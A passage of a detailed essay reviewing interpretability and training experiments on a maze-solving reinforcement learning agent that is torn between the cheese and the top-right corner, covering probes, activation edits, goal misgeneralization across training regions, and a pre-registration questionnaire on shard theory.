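P(a) = e^S(a) / Σ_b e^S(b)

Suppose up leads to the corner, right leads to the cheese, and the totals are S(up) = 3 and S(right) = 1. The mouse is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to go up as right. If zeroing one channel lowers S(up) by 2.5, the ratio falls to about 0.6, and the mouse goes right, toward the cheese, more often than up.

A commenter called this essentially the shard theory picture, in which context switches on several motivational circuits and a final step combines their outputs. The author had not thought of shard theory while writing, but agreed that it fitted well.

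Any network that ends by converting scores into probabilities adds up evidence for each option, so this network's fit with shard theory is less impressive than it sounds. Shard theory makes the stronger claim that the components fall into groups that steer toward different outcomes. Channels 121 and 73 do not divide that way, because each can push the mouse toward the cheese in one maze and toward the corner in another.

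The table also suggests that these two channels are rarely both high at the same decision square. With cheese outside the training region, the mouse's most likely move was up at 95.1% of the decision squares where channel 121 was above 30, and right at 98% of those where channel 73 was. Where both channels are above 30, the most likely move can match only one of them. High values should be about equally common in the two channels, since up and right are symmetrical in these mazes. If so, at most about 7% of the squares where one channel is high can have a high value in the other. The network therefore seems to have mostly favoured one branch before the last layers add anything up, though weaker values and other channels could still compete.

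The author gave tentative meanings to the ten channels with the largest effects on the original pair of mazes. Besides 121 and 73, these include a second "up" channel, two "down" channels, one fairly clear "left" channel, and several that seem to cover two directions. (Channel numbers restart at each layer, so channel 7 here is unrelated to the cheese-tracking channel 7.) Only the meanings of 121 and 73 passed a check on random mazes.

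Zeroing the 16 channels that seemed most important for that pair changed the arrow map a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The test is crude because some of these channels are normally never near zero. Channel 7, for example, ranges from about 20 to 55, so zeroing it gives the last layers a value they never received in training. Even so, the result suggests that information about direction is spread over many channels, much as information about cheese position is spread beyond the eleven channels that Mini and colleagues found.

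### Mazes without walls

The September 2024 study directly examined the claim of contextual activation. Its author, who was taking an introductory course in AI alignment, proposed that cheese influences the mouse only in an area around the cheese, and tested this on the same network in 15×15 mazes with no walls.

In a maze with no walls and no cheese, the mouse headed for the top-right corner only when it was near the edges and corners. In the middle, the arrows showed no consistent direction. A mouse that simply wanted to reach the top-right corner should have headed there from every square.

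The author then added cheese in the top-right corner, and the mouse moved decisively toward it, though not from every position. When the cheese was in one of the other three corners or near the centre, the arrows changed near the cheese but stayed much the same farther away.

The mouse's aimless movement in the middle of an empty maze fits poorly with the idea of a corner goal, but an empty maze is very unlike anything in training. The July 2023 study points out that in Procgen mazes, squares with two odd coordinates are always walls and squares with two even coordinates are always open. Every open square in a training maze therefore touches a wall, at least diagonally. In the empty maze, only the squares at the edge do, because padding surrounds the maze. This may be why the mouse behaves more normally at the edge. The parts of the network that guide it toward the top right may need walls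 to work, so their failure in an open field is little evidence of where they guide the mouse in a maze.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a network from the same family in ordinary mazes with the cheese removed. In one maze, the mouse went up with a probability above 80%, which fits either a habit of going up or a pull toward the corner. They then tested a maze where the mouse could go up or step left, closer to the goal, and it went left with a probability of 96%. That counts against a plain habit of going up, though it is only one maze.

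They also put the mouse in the top-right corner with the cheese at the bottom left, to test whether the corner was a stopping point on the way to the cheese. The mouse went down with a probability of about 51% and left, toward the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%, so the corner does not seem to be a subgoal. The mouse also does not settle there, as it might if it valued being in the corner, although training never rewarded it for waiting.

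### What a probe can and cannot establish

If the cheese affects the network's moves only when the mouse is near it, the network might not represent the cheese's position when the mouse is farther away, or it might represent the position without using it to choose a move. The 2024 study used probes to distinguish these possibilities. A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict a fact from a network's activations, without changing the network. For a yes-or-no fact, a linear probe is the same kind of regression as the one on distances, but its inputs are a layer's activations. If it predicts accurately on new examples, a weighted sum of those activations can extract the fact.

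The author trained probes on the input picture, the output of every residual block, the fully connected layer and the move probabilities. The examples covered all positions of mouse and cheese in an empty maze, and half had no cheese. The author expected probes on the early layers to do well and probes on the late layers to fail when the mouse was far from the cheese, with accuracy dropping suddenly where the network determines whether the cheese matters.

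There was no such drop. The probes were perfect at most layers and still about 90% accurate at the end. The author also restricted each probe to the few activations that correlated best with the presence of cheese. High accuracy took more than 100 activations at the first residual block and more than 50 at the second, but only one at the third, which contains the cheese-tracking channels.

It is a little surprising that a single activation was enough, because the positive patch in channel 55 moves with the cheese, and one fixed cell could not follow it around the maze. The dataset probably helped. Only the mouse and the cheese varied, so an activation that shifted slightly whenever there was cheese anywhere would be enough. In ordinary mazes, changing walls and colours would disturb such a signal. The result shows that the information is easy to find in this setting, but it doesn't establish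 that the activation is a general cheese detector.

The more serious limit, which applies to all probes, is that they can detect information the network doesn't use. Suppose a network has two activations, one that is 1 when there is cheese and one that is 1 when the way up is open, and its output depends only on the second. A probe on the first will detect cheese perfectly, even though the cheese doesn't affect any move. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Such leftovers are likely in the maze network, because whatever enters a residual block survives unless the block cancels it.

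Information that a probe can read from a network may not affect the network's output, in practice as well as in toy examples. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In their final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that represented the objects, but replacing those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing parts changed the answer even though probes could recover little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that disabling features used by both a probe and the model changed the model's output much more often than disabling the same number of features used only by the probe.

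In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes for the agent's plans gave weight to channels that merely correlated with those plans. Edits based on the probe for the agent's own moves redirected it in 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% for edits to the channels they had identified by inspection. For box moves, the rates were closer, at 82.5% and 86.3%.

The probes rule out the explanation that distant cheese has so little effect because the maze network's later layers have lost its position. They cannot show that any layer uses that information. The evidence for its use comes from resampling and retargeting, which changed the mouse's route by changing the cheese signal.

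### Where closeness begins to matter

The 2024 study then measured how much the cheese changes each layer. Write A(c, x) and A(∅, x), as before, for a layer's activations with and without cheese, and n for their number. The author computed

d(x) = ‖A(c, x) − A(∅, x)‖ / √n

where the double bars stand for the length of the vector. Dividing by √n makes large and small layers comparable. The cheese stayed in the bottom-left corner while the mouse moved along the diagonal, from the square next to it to the opposite corner.

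In the early layers, d hardly depended on where the mouse was. Starting at the first residual block of the third IMPALA block, d was larger when the mouse was closer to the cheese. It was largest in the fully connected layer after the convolutions, where it clearly peaked when the mouse was next to the cheese. The difference faded once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally, which is eight moves.

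This helps explain why subtracting the cheese vector works where it does. The method works only if the cheese changes the activations in about the same way wherever the mouse is. In the third IMPALA block, even the size of the change varies, so a single vector should fit badly there. Where the size is constant, the pattern may still vary. Turner remembered the edit also failing at earlier layers, which is still unexplained.

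The author also trained probes to estimate the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese, and scored them by R², the share of the variation in distance that a probe explains. Probes on early layers did poorly. At the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, a probe using 10,000 activations reached 0.98. Probes on the first residual block of the third IMPALA block did best overall, and even one activation there carried a good deal of information about distance. The author suggested finding a distance feature in that layer and editing it, but did not try this, and acknowledged that the study found correlations rather than causes.

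Together, the probes and the differences suggest that the network carries information about the cheese all the way through, and that the mouse's surroundings determine late in the network how much that information affects the move. The retargeting results fit this, since a strong artificial signal in channel 55 also failed to attract the mouse to many squares far from its usual route. The measurements on the diagonal are weak evidence by themselves because they cover only one cheese position, the farthest possible from the training region, in one size of maze with no walls.

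The influence of straight-line distance might reflect a learned weighting or only a side effect of convolutions. The architecture makes a local response easy to learn, but the fully connected layers receive every cell of the last grid, so the network could also learn to respond to cheese on the far side of the maze.

A related network shows a similar order of processing. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* trained a smaller network of the same type on Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects coloured keys in sequence. Probes identified the current target with 97% to 99% accuracy in the second to fourth convolutional layers, but with only 77% in the second fully connected layer. Accuracy for the direction of the next move was highest in that later layer, at 67%, but had already reached 64% in the third convolutional layer. The change from target to direction is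 therefore gradual, and this evidence also comes only from probes.

### Direction rules or two shards

The last convolutional layer has channels that represent "up", "right", "left" or "down", and the network uses them for both the cheese and the corner. This differs from the simplest shard account of the mouse, in which a cheese-shard and a corner-shard each push toward their own destination. One could therefore describe the mouse as a collection of direction heuristics, rules such as "go up when the corridor looks like this and there is cheese above", with no destination represented anywhere.

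Direction channels near the output are weak evidence for that description, because any agent has to end up with a move. Taufeeque and colleagues found four channels in the Sokoban network that mark the agent's next move at the agent's own square, much as channel 121 is high around the mouse, and four more that spread this signal across the grid for the final layers. Editing these two groups made the agent take a different move, chosen by the researchers, in 98.9% and 99.7% of cases respectively. But both groups get their input from other channels that hold a plan many moves long. Someone who looked only at the end of that network could find the "go up" channels and miss the plan.

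The two descriptions also overlap, because a bundle of direction rules that steers toward cheese would be a cheese-shard. A single pool of rules in which the same parts respond to both cheese and corner would count against the two-shard account, because no one could then weaken one attraction without damaging the other. The evidence so far differs by depth, since the eleven cheese-tracking channels mostly carry information about one destination, while channels 121 and 73 carry information about both.

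It would help to extend the pair of mazes from July 2023. The mouse would stay at a decision square where one branch goes up and the other right, and the cheese would stay in place, but walls far from both would change so that the other branch leads to the cheese. The area near the mouse and the direction of the cheese would be the same in both mazes. If the network works out a route, the high value should move from channel 121 to channel 73, but if it relies on local rules, the channels should not change. The original pair showed channel 121 responding to one wall, and repeating the test with increasingly distant walls would measure how much of the route the network takes into account.

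The other experiment would look for separate bundles of activations in the third IMPALA block, between the cheese-tracking channels and the direction channels. It would change the cheese signal by resampling, separately change the route to the corner by editing walls, and record which activations respond to each change. If there are two shards, disabling the activations that respond only to the route change should leave the mouse still making detours for cheese. If there is one pool of rules, few activations will respond to only one change, and disabling those that respond to both will disrupt both cheese-seeking and corner-seeking.

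*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* provides a model for the editing. It used Sokoban levels with a short route and a longer one, and changed the agent's internal plan so that the agent took the longer route. In other levels, built by hand, the edits were meant to make the agent choose well where it otherwise would not. A maze without loops has only one route to each square, so the equivalent test would have to change the destination and check every move on the way there. It would also need an internal plan to edit, and nobody has found one in the maze network.

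## What the training runs show about where the influences came from

Every edit described so far changed a network that had already been trained, so none of them can show that reward created the influence toward cheese. According to shard theory, reward did create it, and the influence should be strongest in situations similar to those where moving toward cheese led to reward.

An experimenter could check this claim by training networks on different arrangements of cheese and comparing how they behave afterwards. Saving copies of one network as it trains and watching each influence appear would give better evidence. The best evidence would identify the weight updates that built an influence and show that it doesn't form without them. The fifteen networks that Langosco and colleagues trained allow only the first test, comparing behavior after training.

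### Fifteen training regions

The fifteen networks differ in the size of the region where the cheese was placed during training. When Langosco and colleagues tested them with cheese anywhere in the maze, networks trained on larger regions did better. The researchers published this result as a curve, without a table of success rates. They were somewhat surprised that the mouse kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often elsewhere in the region.

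Even the 15×15 mouse sometimes doesn't go to the cheese. In April 2023, a reader of the team's statistics guessed that this network would reach the cheese more than 95% of the time. Turner pointed to the curve and called it a nice prediction, but he had also found a few recordings in which the mouse went elsewhere, up and to the right as far as he remembered.

The maze sizes make this less strange. The sides are odd numbers from 3 to 25, which gives twelve sizes. A 15×15 region fills the whole maze at seven of them but covers only 36% of the largest, so cheese at the bottom left of a large maze was still unfamiliar to this mouse. A 5×5 region fills the maze at two sizes and covers 4% of the largest.

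At the other extreme, the 1×1 mouse never goes out of its way for cheese, and the 2×2 mouse rarely does. The 2×2 region hardly differs from a single square because, in Procgen mazes, the corner square is always open and the square diagonally next to it is always a wall. The cheese is therefore either in the corner or right beside it. A mouse that walks to the corner usually picks up the cheese on the way and otherwise ends up one step from it, so training gave the 2×2 mouse almost no reason to look for cheese before reaching the corner. The 3×3 region is the smallest with open squares that are neither the corner nor next to it.

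An example Turner published fits this explanation closely. In seed 16, subtracting the cheese vector from the 2×2 network changed the mouse's moves on only one square, the top-right corner, which had the cheese immediately to its left. A 2×2 mouse has to notice the cheese in exactly this position to collect its reward, so the cheese-seeking here is as narrow as the training that produced it, though this is only one maze.

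### The cheese vector in the other networks

Turner had avoided looking at results from the other networks so that he could test his predictions on them. He gave an 80% probability that subtracting the cheese vector would visibly work in at least 7 of the 14 other settings. By "work" he meant roughly that, in a maze where the mouse goes to the cheese, far fewer arrows would point to the cheese after the subtraction.

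Subtracting the cheese vector worked in all the networks that ever go out of their way for cheese, and Turner concluded that he had been a bit too pessimistic. The 1×1 network passes only trivially, since it has no cheese-seeking to remove, and the 2×2 network is ambiguous. In the 14×14 network, the subtraction left the mouse weakly avoiding the cheese, and Turner suggested that a smaller multiple of the vector might work better.

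The training runs show that the 5×5 network isn't an outlier, and that the cheese affects the same layer in a similar way across a wide range of training regions. They are weaker evidence about where the influences came from. Subtracting the cheese vector mostly hides the cheese, so it should work in any network that uses the cheese's position. Networks that don't use it are the informative cases, and there are only one or two of them.

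### Why reward was not enough for the 1×1 mouse

Like the others, the 1×1 mouse touched cheese every time it received a reward, yet cheese has no effect on its moves. So an object's presence when the reward arrives is not enough to create an influence toward it.

The update rule may explain why. If a network contained one computation that steered to the cheese and another that steered to the corner, both would favour the same moves in every 1×1 training maze. The reward would not distinguish between them, so which one the network learned would depend on which was easier for this architecture to learn, or on the random starting weights. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy uses simpler features or ones the network is already biased towards. Explaining where the influences came from therefore requires both the history of reward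 and some account of what is easy for the network to learn.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes part of this precise. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect at reaching the corner does badly at reaching the cheese. If rewards are scaled so that the return always lies between 0 and 1, and α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, a corner-seeking policy loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the rest. Its average return is therefore at most α below the best possible (0.01 if 1% of levels are distinguishing). If training stops within ε of the best possible return, and α ≤ ε, it can end with a policy that only seeks the corner.

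The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible, since it doesn't model which policies a network tends to learn. The practical counterpart is an experiment in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels and found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably in new levels.

*Minimax Regret* also tested a training method in which an adversary picks levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary has an incentive to pick levels where the cheese is away from the corner. Agents trained this way pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained on a fixed mix of levels, though some still did. Both groups had the same intended goal, so the difference came from the situations in which they could earn reward.

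### The regression on thirteen networks

Mini and colleagues repeated their three-distance regression on the other networks, except the 1×1 and 2×2 networks, which show little or no cheese-seeking. The table gives the coefficients.

| Training region | Steps, decision square to cheese | Straight line, decision square to cheese | Straight line, cheese to corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −0.681 | 0.000 | −1.935 |
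| 4×4 | −0.276 | −0.476 | −1.438 |
| 5×5 | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.278 |
| 6×6 | −1.606 | −0.324 | −1.361 |
| 7×7 | −1.087 | −0.208 | −1.670 |
| 8×8 | −0.759 | −0.606 | −1.833 |
| 9×9 | −0.933 | −0.112 | −1.943 |
| 10×10 | −1.051 | −0.040 | −2.075 |
| 11×11 | −1.102 | 0.000 | −1.212 |
| 12×12 | −0.860 | 0.000 | −1.732 |
| 13×13 | −1.002 | −0.045 | −2.286 |
| 14×14 | −0.743 | 0.150 | −1.394 |
| 15×15 | −0.663 | −0.402 | −1.726 |

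The distance from the cheese to the corner has a large negative coefficient in every network, and the coefficient does not shrink as the region grows. It averages −1.59 over the six networks from 3×3 to 8×8 and −1.74 over the six from 10×10 to 15×15. On a simple similarity account it should shrink, because the 15×15 mouse often earned its reward far from the corner, so distance from the corner should matter less to it than to the 3×3 mouse.

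However, the logistic regression coefficient describes a change in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which is slightly different from the pull of distant cheese. Suppose one mouse reaches nearby cheese 90% of the time and distant cheese 50% of the time, so its log-odds fall from 2.2 to 0. Another mouse reaches nearby cheese 99.9% of the time and distant cheese 99% of the time, so its log-odds fall from 6.9 to 4.6. The two mice would have almost the same coefficient, though the second nearly always gets the cheese. The intercept would distinguish them, but the paper does not give intercepts for these networks.

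The selection of mazes may add to this effect. The paper describes discarding mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, and mentions no larger exclusion for the networks with larger training regions. If the team used the same rule for every network, many of the 15×15 network's test mazes had cheese inside its own training region, where it should nearly always succeed. Its few failures would then mostly occur in mazes with distant cheese, which by itself would give a strongly negative coefficient. The steady coefficient is therefore a puzzle for the similarity account but doesn't refute it.

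The coefficient on the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese is much less stable. It is exactly zero in three networks, within 0.05 of zero in two more, and positive in the 14×14 network. The median is −0.112. The 5×5 network, on which the team based its main claim about visual closeness, has the most negative value of the thirteen.

These values show a faint pattern that the similarity account would predict. They average −0.39 from 3×3 to 8×8 and −0.06 from 10×10 to 15×15. A mouse trained on a larger region more often earned reward from cheese far from the fork, so nearness should matter less to it. But the zero at 3×3 and the −0.402 at 15×15 do not fit this pattern. The two distances from the fork are also correlated, which makes these coefficients harder to interpret.

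### How much noise there is

Each of these regressions uses only about 550 mazes, a tenth as many as the main regression, so the uncertainty in each coefficient is about three times as large. But the paper also says that the team sampled 10,000 mazes for every network, which should have left roughly ten times as many for each regression.

The team fitted the same three distances to the 5×5 network twice, which shows how much the coefficients can vary between samples. From the large sample to the small one, the coefficient on steps went from −0.577 to −0.348 and the one on straight-line distance went from −0.516 to −0.745. Each moved by 0.23 with no change in the network, and their order of importance reversed. Most of the differences between neighbouring rows in the table are no larger than one would expect from this kind of noise. The L1 penalty can also shrink a small effect to zero in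 the table. Mini and colleagues describe the signs as "somewhat stable" across the networks.

The comparison also has only one network per region, so if the 6×6 mouse differs from the 7×7 mouse, the cause could be the region or the random numbers in training. Langosco and colleagues report that the misgeneralization in their main experiments was consistent across several random seeds, and Ulisse Mini retrained networks with the same architecture and saw similar behavior. In the second maze experiment, a mouse trained to reach a yellow line must choose between a yellow gem and a red line. *Colour versus Shape* found the same preference for colour after shrinking the mazes to 5×5 and removing the dead ends. These replications make it unlikely that the broad results are accidents, but establishing a smooth trend would require several networks per region. Langosco and colleagues report that one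 run takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so training ten networks for each of the fifteen regions would take about 4,500 hours.

All fifteen regions also touch the same corner, so comparing them cannot by itself show that the pull toward the top right came from reward there. *Minimax Regret* helps with this, because its mazes usually had the cheese in the top-left corner and ordinary training still produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. A reader of the April statistics suggested a cleaner experiment that would replace the 5×5 block with 25 possible cheese squares scattered over the maze, so the corner would no longer be special. Turner thought this had a good chance of producing something closer to a cheese-shard that works everywhere. The reader also proposed putting the cheese in either the top-right or the bottom-right corner. Turner leaned toward expecting that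 a mouse trained this way would, when it missed the cheese, go far to the right and end up either high or low. Nobody has reported running either experiment.

### Corner first, cheese later

The July 2023 study of the direction channels offers what it calls a wild guess about how the 5×5 mouse came to have both tendencies. The guess is that the mouse first learned to go to the top-right corner, which is easy to learn and often leads near the cheese, and then began to learn to go to the cheese itself. Training stopped once the mouse succeeded every time, before the old goal had disappeared.

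The guess has one detail wrong, since Langosco and colleagues trained every network for a fixed 200 million steps and did not stop at perfect success. But it works nearly as well without the early stop. Once the mouse almost always gets the cheese, the critic predicts this and the advantages become small, so training does little to remove a pull toward the corner that no longer reduces the reward.

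Later experiments make such a mechanism more plausible. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained eight copies of each agent further, each copy on a different object, which gave 96 more agents. Every stage lasted 3 million steps. To measure preferences, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs and 100 episodes per pair.

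The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Agents still valued the features of their first object after the second training stage, even when the second object did not share them. When the two objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more, and the second object's new feature less, than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences a lot.

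Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's network with a few numbers and trains those numbers instead. Let p be the model's probability that the agent reaches the goal object before time runs out. In each stage, the model adjusts its numbers to increase

J = p + τ · h(p)

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the entropy of the outcome, and τ sets how much the model values leaving the outcome uncertain. Setting the derivative to zero gives

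ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1/τ

so the numbers stop changing once the log-odds of reaching the goal are 1/τ.

A simplified version of the model shows how early learning can last. Suppose the log-odds for an object are the weight of its colour plus the weight of its shape, all weights start at 0, and 1/τ is 4. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" together until they sum to 4, at 2 each. If training then switches to a black cross, "cross" already contributes 2, so the remaining 2 is split between the two features, and "cross" ends at 3 and "black" at 1. "Red" stays at 2 because the second stage doesn't affect it. An agent trained only on black crosses would have given "black" a weight of 2. If the order were reversed, "black" would end at 2 and "red" at 1. This reproduces the persistence, the strengthening of shared features, the weakening of new ones and the effect of order. In the full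 model, some features are also more salient than others and some partly resemble each other.

The mouse's case would be similar if it had learned to go to the corner first and this had already earned most of the available reward. Cheese-seeking would then have grown only enough to earn the rest, and the corner tendency would have stayed. The analogy is limited because Brown and Young imposed the order of the two stages, whereas in the maze network any order would have to arise within one continuous run. Their agents also chose between visible objects, while the top-right corner is a place. They measured only behaviour, so their results do not show whether old and new preferences use separate circuits.

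### Watching the influences form

Researchers could test the guess directly with copies of the maze network saved at different points in training. They could place cheese far from the corner, run each copy, and check whether corner-seeking appears before cheese-seeking. They could also apply the same resampling test to channel 55 in each copy to find when the later layers begin to use its signal.

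The team has not published a study of how the influences developed during training. In March 2023, Mini and colleagues wrote that they were excited to release more of Mini's work on how the network's capabilities evolve over training. They showed a reward curve from his retrained network, but the October paper analyses only finished networks. A reward curve can't separate the two influences, because both usually lead to reward in the training mazes.

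*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) is an example of the kind of study that is missing. Its agent learned a shortest path between two places in a grid. The policy went through plateaus of consistent behaviour, with fairly rapid transitions between them. If the maze network learned in stages like these, the plateau before cheese-seeking appeared should be easy to find. The study also estimated the complexity of the network's solution using the local learning coefficient. During the third plateau, this estimate fell gradually in every run while the behaviour hardly changed. Recordings of a mouse at different stages of training could therefore miss changes in the circuits that produce its moves.

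### Tracing an influence to its updates

The maze evidence on whether reinforcement produced these influences comes from comparing networks trained with the cheese in different places. Where the cheese lay in training affected whether the mouse sought it, most clearly in the 1×1 and 2×2 networks. This is reasonable support for the claim that the history of reward shaped the influence toward cheese, but any theory in which training shapes behaviour predicts the same result. Nobody has watched the cheese and corner influences form in the maze network, or shown that particular rewarded episodes produced either of them.

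In the short post *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, Jacob Drori proposes a way to look for that link. Drori starts from Pope and Turner's definition of a shard as a set of contextually activated computations that similar reinforcement events produced, and replaces each vague term with something measurable. A computation becomes a direction in parameter space, which is a pattern of change across the network's weights. A reinforcement event becomes one training update, which is also a change to the weights. Two updates count as similar if they belong to the same cluster.

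Drori suggests finding the clusters with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and is trained to rebuild each example as a sum of only a few of them. Researchers usually train one on activations, but here the examples would be weight updates. If many updates shared one direction, perhaps because the mouse had just reached cheese by turning left at a fork, the dictionary should contain that direction. Drori would call that direction a shard, and the updates that use it would be the reinforcement events that produced it. One update can use several directions, so a single rewarded episode could strengthen several shards.

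Drori lists three obstacles. Storing enough updates takes a great deal of memory, so he suggests studying only some of the weights, or training the autoencoder during reinforcement learning with a small store of recent updates. The autoencoder may also have too many weights to train, and he points to an existing method that compresses it. Finally, there may be no way to rebuild updates accurately from a small number of directions, but he is hopeful because a 2025 study of language models found that reinforcement learning made sparse changes to them. The post reports no experiment and ends by suggesting that someone try the approach.

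The maze network would be a convenient place to start. It has 3.5 million weights, so one update takes about 14 megabytes. Based on the settings Langosco and colleagues list, a full run has roughly 70,000 to 300,000 updates, depending on how their parallel workers combined their data. The complete history would fill one to four terabytes, a manageable amount. The autoencoder would be harder to handle because a dictionary of only 1,000 directions would need about 7 billion weights without compression.

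A direction found this way would still need testing before it counted as an influence toward cheese. Drori's definition, like shard theory's short one, would also include mere habits, because it groups updates by how they change the weights and not by how they affect the mouse's behavior. An experimenter would have to remove the direction from the finished network's weights and check that the mouse stopped making detours for cheese but still reached the corner. The updates in the direction's cluster would also have to come mainly from episodes in which the cheese's position decided which way the mouse should turn.

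## What was predicted beforehand and what rival accounts expected

Nobody has watched the mouse's tendencies form, so much of the case for shard theory depends on how well its proponents forecast what the finished network would do. A result supports a theory to the extent that the result was more probable under that theory than under its rivals. For two theories A and B and a result E,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] · [P(A) / P(B)]

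The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. As an illustration with invented numbers, let E be the finding that the mouse goes for the cheese in some mazes and not in others, depending on a few distances, and suppose E has probability 0.8 under shard theory and 0.2 if the network has one fixed goal. The ratio is then 4, so someone who initially thought a single goal three times as likely as shard theory should now favor shard theory by 4 to 3. But if E also has probability 0.8 for a network that learned a loose collection of habits, the ratio between that account and shard theory is 1, and E gives no reason to prefer either.

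### The questionnaire

About a week before the first results appeared in March 2023, Turner published *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which invited readers to write down their own forecasts as credences (probabilities that express how strongly someone believes a claim). The team had already finished its first round of experiments, and its members had been recording private forecasts along the way. Turner described the training and promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive.

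One question asked readers to divide 100% among three descriptions of the network. The table shows the four numerical answers.

| Respondent | One goal that it plans for | Several goals, active in different contexts | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 0.5% | no number | 99% |

A fifth respondent wrote that a single goal would be surprising and leaned toward several goals. This respondent also thought something stranger was quite likely, because the inside of a network is seldom tidy.

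Respondents were also asked how likely the team was to conclude that the policy combined at least two parts, one roughly pursuing cheese and the other the top-right corner. Five people gave between 60% and 85%. Respondent D wrote "conclude what you want%", a fair complaint, since the question is about the researchers' verdict rather than the network.

Readers also predicted whether the team could edit activations to cut how often the mouse got the cheese by a given share, without reducing how often it reached the corner by more than a quarter.

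| Respondent | Cut of 50% | Cut of 70% | Cut of 90% | Cut of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 85% | 80% | 66% | 60% |
| D | 92% | 85% | 70% | 55% |

Subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of moving toward the cheese at the decision square by about 96%. This doesn't measure how often the mouse gets the cheese, but it suggests that the edit achieves a 90% reduction, though perhaps not a 99% one. All three respondents had given a 90% cut at least even odds, so this result did not surprise them much.

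The forecasters thought retargeting was less likely. Five people gave probabilities of 1%, 10%, 15%, 35% and 40% that, in at least 75% of random mazes, the team could easily send the mouse to a range of destinations by editing at most 0.01% of the activations. The edit to channel 55 is within that limit, changing about 0.003% of the layer, but nobody can score the forecasts because the team did not report the share of mazes in which the edit works well enough.

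Another respondent was 75% confident that the team would not find a way to send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time, even by editing up to 10% of the activations. Turner later guessed that this forecast was wrong about the top left but correct about the bottom right.

### What the team forecast and what it missed

Mini and colleagues say that they used shard theory to predict the effect of straight-line distance to the cheese. Turner proposed only one behavioural experiment before the project began, which was to check whether this distance mattered after controlling for the number of steps. He also recalls registering a forecast before he saw how the mouse behaved in new mazes. He expected it to tend toward the top-right region and to search for cheese more strongly once it was there, because training had reinforced cheese-seeking most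 strongly in that region.

Turner's forecast about the region was roughly right. The forecast about straight-line distance was riskier, because reasoning from discounted reward does not predict an effect of straight-line distance. That effect would have been the team's best evidence if it had held up, but it is weak and did not replicate in a second batch of mazes.

The team predicted the wrong sign for the fourth distance, from the decision square to the 5×5 region. They had also expected the network to have only a cheese goal and a corner goal, but its behavior in some mazes did not fit that expectation.

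An appendix to Turner's questionnaire asked which distances would matter with the others held fixed. One respondent did better than the team on the distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region, giving only a 40% chance that a shorter distance would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese. The same person gave a 92% chance that fewer steps from the cheese to the top-right square would make cheese-seeking more likely. That forecast was wrong, since more steps went with more cheese-seeking when the other distances were in the regression.

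Turner tested his hunch about channel 55 before writing down a forecast. As a result, there is no recorded forecast based on shard theory for the retargeting result, which the questionnaire's respondents found hardest to believe.

The team promised a post reviewing its own predictions but seems never to have published it. Some of its forecasts, both right and wrong, are known from passing remarks, but without the full list readers cannot tell how often the team was right.

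### Questions without answers

Turner later told a reader that the team did not have answers to all of the questions. He had included some so that the questionnaire would not give away what the team had found.

One such question was how often the policy's most probable move agrees with the critic. Respondent D gave a 95% probability that they agree at least half the time at the decision squares of unfamiliar mazes, and respondent B gave 30%. The answer bears on shard theory because a policy that followed the critic's estimates would look more like an agent maximizing expected reward, while frequent disagreement would suggest that the policy had learned influences of its own. Mini and colleagues listed this comparison among the work they hoped to release.

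Another question was whether the team could turn the network into a pure cheese-seeker with less than 10% of the original training. The estimated probabilities ranged from 0.001% to 85%. The March post reports no attempt at this.

One reader who liked the exercise asked whether the team had written down two forecasts for each experiment, one in case its assumptions were true and one in case they were false. The reader warned that people who record only one forecast can explain away a miss and keep the assumptions they like best. Two forecasts are also needed to calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the result under the assumptions with its probability under the rival.

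### Whether the forecasts were particular to shard theory

Several respondents reached similar forecasts through different reasoning. One expected the mouse to go to cheese within about five squares, measured in a straight line rather than in steps, and otherwise to head for the top right. This respondent argued that the top-right square's position in the image varies with maze size, and that a convolutional network can most easily learn one rule for nearby cheese and apply it everywhere. The respondent had talked with the team and may have picked up hints, but the argument does not depend on shards.

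Respondent D expected the network to spread information outward from the cheese and from the mouse, and to fall back on rules such as "get to the top right corner first" when the two were far apart. Respondent B expected filters that push the mouse away from the bottom left and pull it toward the top right. Neither explanation mentions shards, and either mechanism would produce a mouse that sometimes takes the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

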